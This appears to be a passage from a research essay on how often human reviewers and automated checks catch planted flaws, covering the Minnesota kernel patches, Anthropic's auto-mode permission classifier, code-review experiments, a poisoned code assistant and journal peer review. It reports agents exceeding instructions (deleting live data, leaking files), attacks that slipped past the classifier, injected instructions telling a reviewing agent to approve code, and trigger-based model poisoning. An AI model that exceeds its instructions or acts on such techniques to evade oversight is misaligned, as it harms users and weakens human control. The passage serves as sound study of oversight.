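The strongest reason to treat deceit differently is what happens after review. Kroah-Hartman's kind of trust suits honest contributors, who want their mistakes found and will help fix them. Someone who plants a flaw does neither, and may exploit it before anyone else finds it. A project can therefore tolerate a mediocre catch rate for mistakes much more easily than the same rate for planted flaws.

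This claim is narrower than saying that review cannot stop deceit. Review has sometimes stopped it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) credits manual review, along with luck, for stopping the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. Attempts that nobody noticed are missing from that record.

### Testing people who have not agreed to it

A larger version of the Minnesota experiment could settle much of this, but it would be hard to justify. Wu and Lu (2021) admitted in their withdrawal letter that they had made the maintainers research subjects without their consent and wasted their time. They had not consulted the university's ethics board beforehand because they thought they were studying a process, not people. The board exempted the study afterwards, but according to gouttegd, the conference organisers found that the researchers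 had given the board too little detail. Sarah Jamie Lewis and three other researchers had raised the issue months before the ban in a letter to the organisers titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*.

A realistic test needs reviewers who don't expect planted flaws, and those reviewers haven't agreed to take part. Wu and Lu now recommend getting approval from a project's leaders first. Readers discussing LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared this with the fake phishing emails that some employers send to their own staff. One replied that a senior manager authorises those tests, and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. The kernel has about 4,000 contributors a year from more than 450 companies, and it is doubtful that anyone could consent for them all.

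## The view that people should not have to approve every action

The kernel maintainers who received the planted patches had hours to answer each one. A developer using a coding agent may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, most of them for harmless commands, while trying to concentrate on other work. Some people argue that so many prompts weaken human review, because routine ones use up the developer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. They would leave routine approvals to an automatic check and have people judge plans and the few steps that could do serious damage.

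Many developers have already stopped approving every action. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit almost any action, because they let Claude Code run scripts in a programming language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts switched off.

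Letting agents act without approval can lead to lost or leaked files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents destroying or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involve both). The 80 cases could support either side of the debate. Those users may have turned off approval prompts because there were too many, but human review might also have prevented some of the damage.

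The researchers' solution is a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them all together. While the agent works, the filesystem interrupts the user only for sensitive steps that nobody can undo, such as reading a private key.

### How an automatic check replaces the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most of the decisions users used to make about whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure.

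The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without any check. Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that decision is to block, it examines the action again with more careful reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could make a dangerous command look acceptable. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

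In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not want it to overwrite the branch's history.

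### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The main evidence for auto mode is the experiment in which paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

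| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the 89.0% the classifier caught alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so people and the classifier seem to have trouble with some of the same commands.

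Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands near the start and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fading attention may explain this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the beginning.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at risk. But the commands were undisguised, and people would presumably have blocked even fewer if an attacker had made them look ordinary. The classifier might have done worse then too. How these effects balance is unclear, but they would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

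Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment's but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

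### Judging plans instead of commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic concludes that users look at plans more closely, which is plausible because plans are usually easier to read than commands and users know what they wanted done.

However, the rejection rate for plans, like the one for prompts, doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers catch. Many users probably reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 34% when it is about to run a risky command. A planted flaw is also unlikely to appear in a plan. A plan for one of the Minnesota patches would have said "fix a memory leak", and most reviewers would have approved it.

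### The case against human code review

Anthropic's argument applies to individual actions, and people would still review the finished code. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files unchecked partly because someone can inspect the changes later. Companies such as Adobe and Nuro use it to produce pull requests that their engineers then review. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that this later review should also no longer be mandatory for most changes.

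Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, thinks reviews of agents' code turn into "rubber-stamps". An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error. The tests pass, and checking the code properly would take more effort than the reviewer can spare, so she approves it.

Monperrus's other main argument is that agents help developers write more code but reviewers don't read any faster, so either the queue grows or each change gets less time. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He would have a second, independent agent review most changes, including bug fixes and small features. People would step in when the agents were uncertain or the risk was high. They would also keep approving new architecture, as well as any code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

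The volume of code is a strong argument for this view. Fagan's inspectors would have needed eight hours each just to prepare for a thousand lines, and 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents write.

The claim about rubber stamps has less evidence. Monperrus did no new experiment, and the source he cites for this claim is a 2015 article about code review at Microsoft, published long before today's coding agents. He may still be right, but a low catch rate for people would not show that agents do better. Much of his evidence for agents' abilities comes from a benchmark in which they fix reported bugs, which is a different task from finding a planted flaw. He also acknowledges that an attacker could put instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it. This attack would not work on a human reviewer,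 and nobody has found a complete defense against it.

### A study in which people blocked more

People sometimes do better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of its task, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

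One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They approved 96 of the 238 actions outside the task, so they blocked about 60%. They also refused 6% of the actions that the task required. Thirty of the 96 approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Perhaps people wanted the call, in which case approving it was hardly a mistake. Excluding the call, the group blocked 68%.

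A second group of 35 set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group blocked only 40% of the actions outside the task. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically.

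The third group, of 44 people, tried something close to what Anthropic proposes. A model approved eight routine actions itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. If routine prompts use up attention, these people should have judged the remaining actions more carefully. They blocked 54%, slightly less than the group that decided everything, though chance could easily explain the difference. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to wear anyone out, so this is only weak evidence against the attention argument.

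### Why the catch rates differ so much

Part of the gap between 60% and 13.6% may come from how easy the prompts were to understand. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". A shell command can be just as destructive, but someone reading it quickly may not notice.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display affects people's judgments of an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers, divided among four displays, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In the paper's main example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The user said to send only summary totals, but the report contains the raw invoices.

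Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, and 24.2% when the display repeated the user's instructions, showed the relevant history and stated the consequence. They approved 32.5% when shown a plain log with the same facts, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the additional information.

Because Yan and Hossain and colleagues also recorded how often people refused sound requests, their results can be converted into the sensitivity measure *d′*:

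| Reviewers | Bad actions shown | Bad actions refused | Sound actions refused | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | 5.9% | 1.81 |

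The clearer display made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. It also made them more likely to refuse requests in general, which accounts for some of the extra catches. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so someone who answered 200 prompts a day would spend nearly two hours on them instead of 54 minutes. Clearer prompts are therefore most practical where there are few of them, which supports leaving routine approvals to a machine.

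Clarity does not fully explain the difference, because even people shown the conventional prompt caught bad actions at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The share of bad actions probably matters too. In these two studies, a bad action appeared every two or three prompts, and someone who has just refused a suspicious request is likely to look harder at the next. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, possibly among dozens of ordinary ones.

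The participants also had different jobs. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding tasks, which the prompts interrupted. Before the simulated day, Yan's participants answered questions about whether an assistant should do things such as buy an add-on they had not asked for or read their private messages. These questions gave them a further hint, because several of the bad actions that followed were nearly identical to the examples.

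The number of prompts probably explains less. Yan's participants answered at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

Developers at work resemble Anthropic's testers in most of these respects. Dangerous requests are rare, many appear as commands, and the developers are busy with something else. The main difference is that developers have their own files to protect. Given the similarities, the catch rate for ordinary permission prompts seems likely to be closer to 13.6% than to 60%, although neither study measured developers working on their own projects.

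### How developers say they answer prompts

Developers describe themselves as fairly careful with permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated their care, since few people like to say that they approve things unread.

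Interviews for the same study suggest that the number of prompts matters. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one practitioner said. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

Practitioners also said they save their attention for requests that seem dangerous. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these answers are accurate, many people already divide their attention roughly as Anthropic recommends, and they would lose little without the routine prompts.

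The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that knowing the stakes are high does not reliably make people more careful. It covered seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Developers checked the reading of passwords and other sensitive files most closely, but 21% still often approved it without close review. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types less carefully than other developers did. Those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve something without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest).

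### Reasons to keep people at the gate

Users can answer some questions that a classifier can only try to infer. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user already knows. A user may not understand every command, but she can say whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the ones on the shared server. This is a good reason to ask people what they intend, which does not require asking them about every command.

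Auto mode can also miss deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks intended to get past it, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 52% of the time. Auto mode limits this by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row. But many people use the same classifier, so an attacker who found one command that passed could try it on all of them. Human reviewers vary more, so a command that one person approves might alarm another.

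Anthropic itself advises users to personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that the switch was "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

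The advice to ask for approval rarely, and only before serious steps, is sensible, but people in the experiment approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. The advice depends on the same people looking much harder when prompts are rare. They may do so, especially if each prompt states the consequences and they have time to think, but none of these experiments tested this with developers whose own systems were at risk.

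## How often one reviewer finds a planted flaw in code

Code reviewers have far more time than people answering permission prompts, but they also miss many planted flaws. In two experiments where nobody had asked the reviewers to look for security problems, the share who found a given flaw ranged from 3% to 65%. Much of that variation came from which flaw was planted.

### Two flaws with the same cause

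In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The change was about 140 lines long, and participants read it as a diff in a tool that looked like ordinary review software. The researchers told participants they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

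Each participant received a version with one of two vulnerabilities. Both exist because the program uses whatever someone enters without checking it first.

Eighty participants reviewed code with a database injection flaw. To look up an employee, the program takes the ID a user typed and puts it between two quotation marks in a database command. If the user types `A17`, the database looks for employee A17. If the user types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the ID early and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then looks for employees whose ID is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. Textbooks teach this attack, and a popular web comic has a joke about it.

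The other 66 participants were given code that never checks a quantity the user enters, so a user can gain something by entering a negative number. Suppose a program subtracts the days an employee requests from the days she has left. If she has 20 days and requests −5, the program calculates 20 − (−5) and gives her 25. A one-line test that the number is positive would prevent this, but code without it looks like ordinary arithmetic.

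| | Database injection | Negative quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |
| Found an ordinary bug in the same code | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |

The catch rate for the injection was three times as high. Braz and colleagues describe the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52).

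Neither flaw takes specialist skill to fix. The difference is probably that a reviewer who has read about injection can recognise it from the pasted text and quotation marks visible in the line. To find the negative quantity, she has to imagine an input nobody intended and work out who would benefit from it. Most reviewers who found it said they habitually checked inputs.

The researchers also planted an ordinary bug, a mistake in handling an unusual case, to see whether people were taking the task seriously. More than half of the negative-quantity group found that bug, and many of them still missed the vulnerability, so carelessness doesn't explain the low figure.

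### Warning reviewers that a flaw exists

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the study was about security and that the code contained a vulnerability. They did not say what kind it was or where to look. Anyone who had missed it could then review the code again.

Of the 28 people who had missed the injection, 13 now found it. Most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security, so they could recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it. Three said they had noticed it the first time but had not been confident enough to report it.

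The warning helped much less with the negative quantity. Only 7 of the 52 people who had missed it found it on the second attempt, although they now knew that something was wrong in about 145 lines of code. Eight of those who never found it said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The Linux maintainer who reviewed the Minnesota driver patch also found a different bug close to the planted one. In the experiment, however, people who found the ordinary bug were not measurably less likely to find the vulnerability. This result gives little support to the idea that an attacker could hide a vulnerability by leaving a small mistake for the reviewer to catch.

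Counting both attempts, 81% of participants found the injection and 32% found the negative quantity. These figures are best read as what such reviewers can find when they know a flaw is there, which is a stronger warning than any real reviewer gets.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

A team could more easily give its reviewers a general instruction to think about security. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this on 150 people, who reviewed a 160-line change that let users register for a web service and contained two planted flaws.

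One flaw was in the error handling. When a database command failed, the program copied the whole command into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, so anyone with access to the log could read the password.

The other flaw was an outdated way of protecting stored passwords. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can simply unscramble. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, scramble each guess and compare the result with the stolen hashes. The program used a scrambling method called MD5, which lets a thief test guesses very quickly.

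| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the MD5 hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and a 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and a 7-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction, which came with a definition of a software vulnerability, raised both catch rates by about 40 percentage points. Because the instruction takes almost no effort to give, this is probably the most useful practical result in the research on planted flaws in code. The result is consistent with the survey by Braz and Bacchelli, in which few practitioners mentioned security until someone raised it. One participant who had received no instruction said he had been concentrating on structure and readability. Another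 said he would have expected a separate security assessment.

Braz and colleagues report how many reviewers found the flaws but not how often reviewers objected to sound code, so some of the improvement may come from reviewers objecting more readily in general. Each reviewer also did only one review, and nobody knows whether the instruction would still work after a reviewer had seen it on every pull request for a year.

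The exact rates are also uncertain because the groups were small. One catch among 33 reviewers is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to 16%, and seven catches with a rate from 9% to 39%. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference the instruction made.

### Why the checklists added nothing

Both checklists were based on one published by OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security. The longer one included some questions that did not apply to the change, which the researchers removed from the shorter one. Both had questions that pointed towards the two planted flaws.

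Reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers who had only the instruction. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) wrongly cites this experiment as evidence that checklists help. Checklist users did better than reviewers who had heard nothing about security, but so did everyone else who received the instruction. A modest benefit is still possible, because the groups were too small to rule out an improvement of up to about 20 percentage points.

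Participants' comments suggest why the checklists did so little. A list can remind reviewers to check how a program protects passwords, but those who believe MD5 is safe will check and move on, as one participant did after judging it "a good choice". Others ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. The list did help some people, including one who went back to see what the program was writing to its log. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it had been useful.

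### Experience and knowledge

*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, including database injections. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more years of experience were not reliably better at finding them.

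In that experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill probably came from how readily they flagged code.

Neither experiment by Braz's group found a measurable effect of years in professional software development. In the 2021 experiment, participants did better if they reviewed code often or said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. In the 2022 experiment, participants who said they thought about vulnerabilities were also more likely to find the logged password, as were those who spent longer on the review. The extra time may not be the cause, since careful reviewers may both take longer and find more.

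Knowing about the particular flaw seems to help a lot. The only uninstructed participant who found the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Two security engineers who tried the 2022 task before the experiment each found both flaws. Instructed reviewers who missed MD5 most often gave lack of knowledge as the reason.

People who spot one flaw may be little more likely than others to spot another, even a closely related one. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, asked 238 people, most of them computer science students, to identify the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. Of the participants, 41.2% found the mistake in how one piece handled a secret key, and 18.5% found the mistake in the other's encryption. Only 8.4% found both, close to the 7.6% expected if the two abilities were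 unrelated.

This makes it risky to assume that a reviewer who "knows security" will recognise whatever an attacker chooses.

Familiarity with the program also helps. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, describes a study of more than 100,000 reviews from open-source projects such as Linux and Apache. In that study, a reviewer's expertise in the part of the program under review was a good indicator of review quality. The participants in the experiments by Braz's group lacked this advantage because the researchers wrote new code so that nobody would already know it.

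### What reviewers catch and miss in real projects

Records from real projects can show whether reviewers who know the code well miss some kinds of flaw more often than others, but the records can't supply a catch rate.

di Biase and colleagues took a random sample of 1,155 comments that Chromium's reviewers wrote in 2014. Eleven of them, about 1%, concerned security. This doesn't show that reviewers were neglecting security, since most changes may have had no security problem to mention.

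The researchers then collected 71 security flaws that reviewers had caught and 114 that they had missed. The most common kinds, and a few with large differences, were:

| Kind of flaw | Caught (of 71) | Missed (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in someone else's browser | 15 | 12 |
| C++ errors such as use-after-free | 8 | 33 |
| Buffer overruns, where a program goes past the end of a block of memory | 6 | 18 |
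| Information leaks | 5 | 1 |
| Command injection, where an attacker's input becomes a system command | 0 | 7 |

The caught flaws came from a keyword search of review comments, and the missed ones came from a public list of vulnerabilities. The totals therefore don't give a catch rate, but each flaw type's share of the two groups can be compared. Cross-site scripting made up 21% of the caught flaws and 10% of the missed ones, while the C++ errors made up 11% of the caught flaws and 29% of the missed ones.

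The C++ result suggests that reviewers don't always catch familiar kinds of flaws. Chromium has a long history of memory errors, and its developers surely know about them. di Biase and colleagues were surprised that reviewers missed so many, because they thought a reviewer could usually confirm such an error from the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. But a use-after-free has no recognizable pattern like the quotation marks in a database injection. The reviewer may have to work out when each part of the program releases the memory, and a careful reader can easily miss that, as the Minnesota patches showed. Familiarity probably helps most when the flaw looks the same each time.

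Charoenwet and colleagues found a similar gap in two other projects, OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. They used software to rank 135,560 review comments by their similarity to descriptions of known weaknesses, then read 6,146 of them. These contained 311 distinct security concerns covering 35 of 40 categories of weakness, so reviewers can evidently notice almost any kind of flaw at least some of the time.

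However, reviewers seldom raised the kind of flaw that caused the most trouble. Errors in handling blocks of memory, the category that includes Heartbleed, accounted for 21% of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities but only 4% of the concerns its reviewers raised. For PHP, the figures were 29% and 3%. Authors and automatic tools may have removed many such errors before review, leaving fewer for reviewers to find, but the ones that became known vulnerabilities still got through review.

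### Concerns that did not stop the code

In an experiment, a flaw counts as caught once the reviewer writes it down, but in a real project someone still has to act on the comment. Charoenwet and colleagues tracked what happened to 309 of the concerns reviewers raised.

Developers tried to fix 126 of the concerns in the same pull request. They agreed to fix another 42 in a separate change, but maintainers merged the code in 23 of those cases, and the researchers could not confirm that every promised fix was made. Another 58 discussions ended without agreement on what to do, and in 23 of them maintainers merged the code with no sign that anyone had addressed the concern.

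Altogether, 46 of the 309 concerns (15%) were about code that went into the project before anyone fixed the problem. Some of those problems may have been harmless. Still, a catch rate from an experiment will be somewhat higher than the share of flaws an approval gate stops, because reviewers who notice a flaw don't always hold up the change. An attacker could reply to an awkward comment by promising a fix in his next pull request, which would be a normal answer from an honest developer.

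### Flaws suggested by an AI assistant

Oh and colleagues tested how often developers notice a planted flaw when they ask an AI assistant for code. These developers are trying to finish a task, whereas reviewers know they are supposed to look for problems.

The researchers poisoned a code-writing model by training it on insecure examples so that it would suggest vulnerable code when a request contained certain ordinary words. An attacker could do the same by publishing insecure code where model makers are likely to collect it. Thirty professional developers from three companies, averaging ten years of programming experience, then wrote three short programs without being told about the poisoning. Ten could ask the poisoned model for whole blocks of code, ten had a poisoned tool that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no assistant.

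The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, to look up records in a database and to find a website's numerical address. The suggested code for these tasks had four flaws:

| Planted flaw | Accepted from the block-writing assistant | Similar flaw written without an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key written into the program | 9 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak form of encryption | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
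| Database injection | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Input passed to a system command | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

(One developer without an assistant failed to complete the encryption task.)

Developers accepted 33 of the 40 flaws, and four of the other seven were not catches. One developer declined three suggestions because he doubted that the tool worked, not because he saw a security problem. Another wrote her own code for one task without consulting the assistant. In the remaining three cases, someone changed the flawed part of the suggestion. In one of these, the published correction blocks only two special characters, so an attacker could still add their own command after a semicolon.

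Security expertise gave limited protection. Four of the ten developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, and two of them accepted every planted flaw. Developers tended to skim the suggested code, run it and submit it if the output looked right. This check would rarely reveal a flaw, because vulnerable code usually produces the right output for ordinary inputs.

The database injection allows a rough comparison with code review. In the 2021 experiment, 65% of reviewers found an injection, but here only one developer in ten avoided the one the assistant suggested. The size of the gap is uncertain because the participants and the code were different and the second group was tiny. A likely reason for the gap is that the reviewers were reading to criticise the code, while the developers were trying to finish it. The developers may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaw. Nine of the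 ten developers without an assistant wrote an injection themselves, and people are unlikely to object to code they would have written the same way.

Developers accepted fewer flaws with line completion (13 of 40). This was because many of them copied code from the web before the tool could suggest any, rather than because they examined its suggestions more closely.

These results support GitHub's rule that the person who asked an agent for a change can't supply the required approval. She has probably looked at the code already, but mainly to see whether it does what she wanted.

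### Which way the experiments err

These experiments could understate how often reviewers catch flaws in practice. The participants did not know the code, had no colleagues to ask and had nothing to lose if they missed the flaw. In the experiments by Braz's group, the only reward was a $5 donation to charity. A maintainer who has worked on a program for years, and who will have to repair it if it breaks, would presumably look harder and understand the code better.

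Other features raise the rates. The changes were only 140 to 160 lines long, and the screen showed everything a reviewer needed to see the flaw. A real flaw may depend on code in another file, as the planted kernel bugs did. Braz's group also excluded people who skipped or skimmed the task, which ordinary review does not do. In 2022, 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it, and the researchers later removed another 15, including some who had written no comments.

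Above all, the researchers did not disguise the flaws by hiding them behind a useful fix or testing several versions to see which looked most innocent. They based the flaws on standard published examples and, in 2022, chose them partly because a common checklist covers them. An attacker would also have little reason to use a database injection, which most reviewers found, when four in five missed an unchecked number.

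No experiment has measured both, so it is hard to say how far a real maintainer's advantages make up for this. When a reviewer reads a short change without being asked to think about security, the catch rates for the three less recognisable flaws (3%, 21% and 21%) are a better guide to how often a deliberate attack would be caught than the 65% for the injection. The rates would probably be lower still for large changes and well-hidden flaws. A reviewer who knows the code and is looking for security problems could perhaps catch around half of flaws like those in the 2022 experiment.

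## How often readers find planted errors in documents

Expert reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors that researchers planted in medical papers. People checking small spreadsheets usually found more than half. As with code, the share found depended heavily on the kind of error, but document readers often have fewer ways than code reviewers to check a suspected error.

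### Planted errors in medical papers

Scientific journals use peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a submitted paper and advise the editor whether to publish it. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses each.

The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a measurable difference. One group didn't know about the study, and there is no sign that this mattered either.

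*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger trial of whether training helps. The trial recruited 609 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them three papers over several months. Each paper described a randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance, and contained nine major and five minor planted errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, or 29%. Some then attended a one-day workshop, some received a self-study package, and the rest had no training.

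| Training | Major errors found in second paper, of 9 | Major errors found in third paper, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-study package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Two to three months after training, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers. Six months later the gap had narrowed, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. About four in five people in each training group had expected their reviews to improve.

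These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough flaws to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One person who reviewed a doctored *BMJ* paper wrote to Times Higher Education that the review had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. An experimenter would have scored that review as catching three of the eight flaws.

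The journal's review process also screened out flawed work better than one would expect from the error counts. Untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of the reviewers recommended rejecting it. A reviewer doesn't need to find all nine errors to see that a paper is bad. This gives little protection against an attacker, who would plant one error in an otherwise sound paper, leaving the reviewer only one to find. The trial also had no undamaged version for comparison, so nobody knows how many reviewers would have rejected the paper without the planted errors.

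### Which errors reviewers noticed

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a later analysis of which errors reviewers found in the same trial. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, meaning that the assignment to treatments was not left to chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Medical researchers learn early to check a trial's randomisation, so this error may resemble the database injection that most code reviewers recognised.

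Reviewers did worse on errors about the study's context. To find these, a reader probably has to know the earlier research or look it up.

A paper's conclusion can also affect how many errors people find. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Each received one of two versions of a paper, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its identical methods lower marks. An attacker might therefore have more success hiding an error in a document whose conclusion readers hoped for.

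Clinicians may overlook omissions in AI-drafted notes, and AI reviewers can miss omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors. All the systems missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions.

An online tool that takes reviewers through each item a report should include may help them notice omissions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* covers 120 published reports of medical trials, many of which left out details that readers need. The journals' usual reviewers had flagged 19% of the inadequately reported items, while early-career researchers trained to use such a tool flagged 84%. The early-career researchers also objected to 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual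 reviewers.

These rates correspond to a *d′* (a measure of sensitivity) of 1.31 for the researchers with the tool and very close to zero for ordinary review, so the usual reviewers' comments on these items were unrelated to whether anything was missing. This is a harsh test, since nobody had asked them to check the items one by one. Still, the improvement is far larger than any that code reviewers got from the security checklists. A list may be more useful when the flaw is something missing, because readers can see from it what should be there.

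### Errors in spreadsheets

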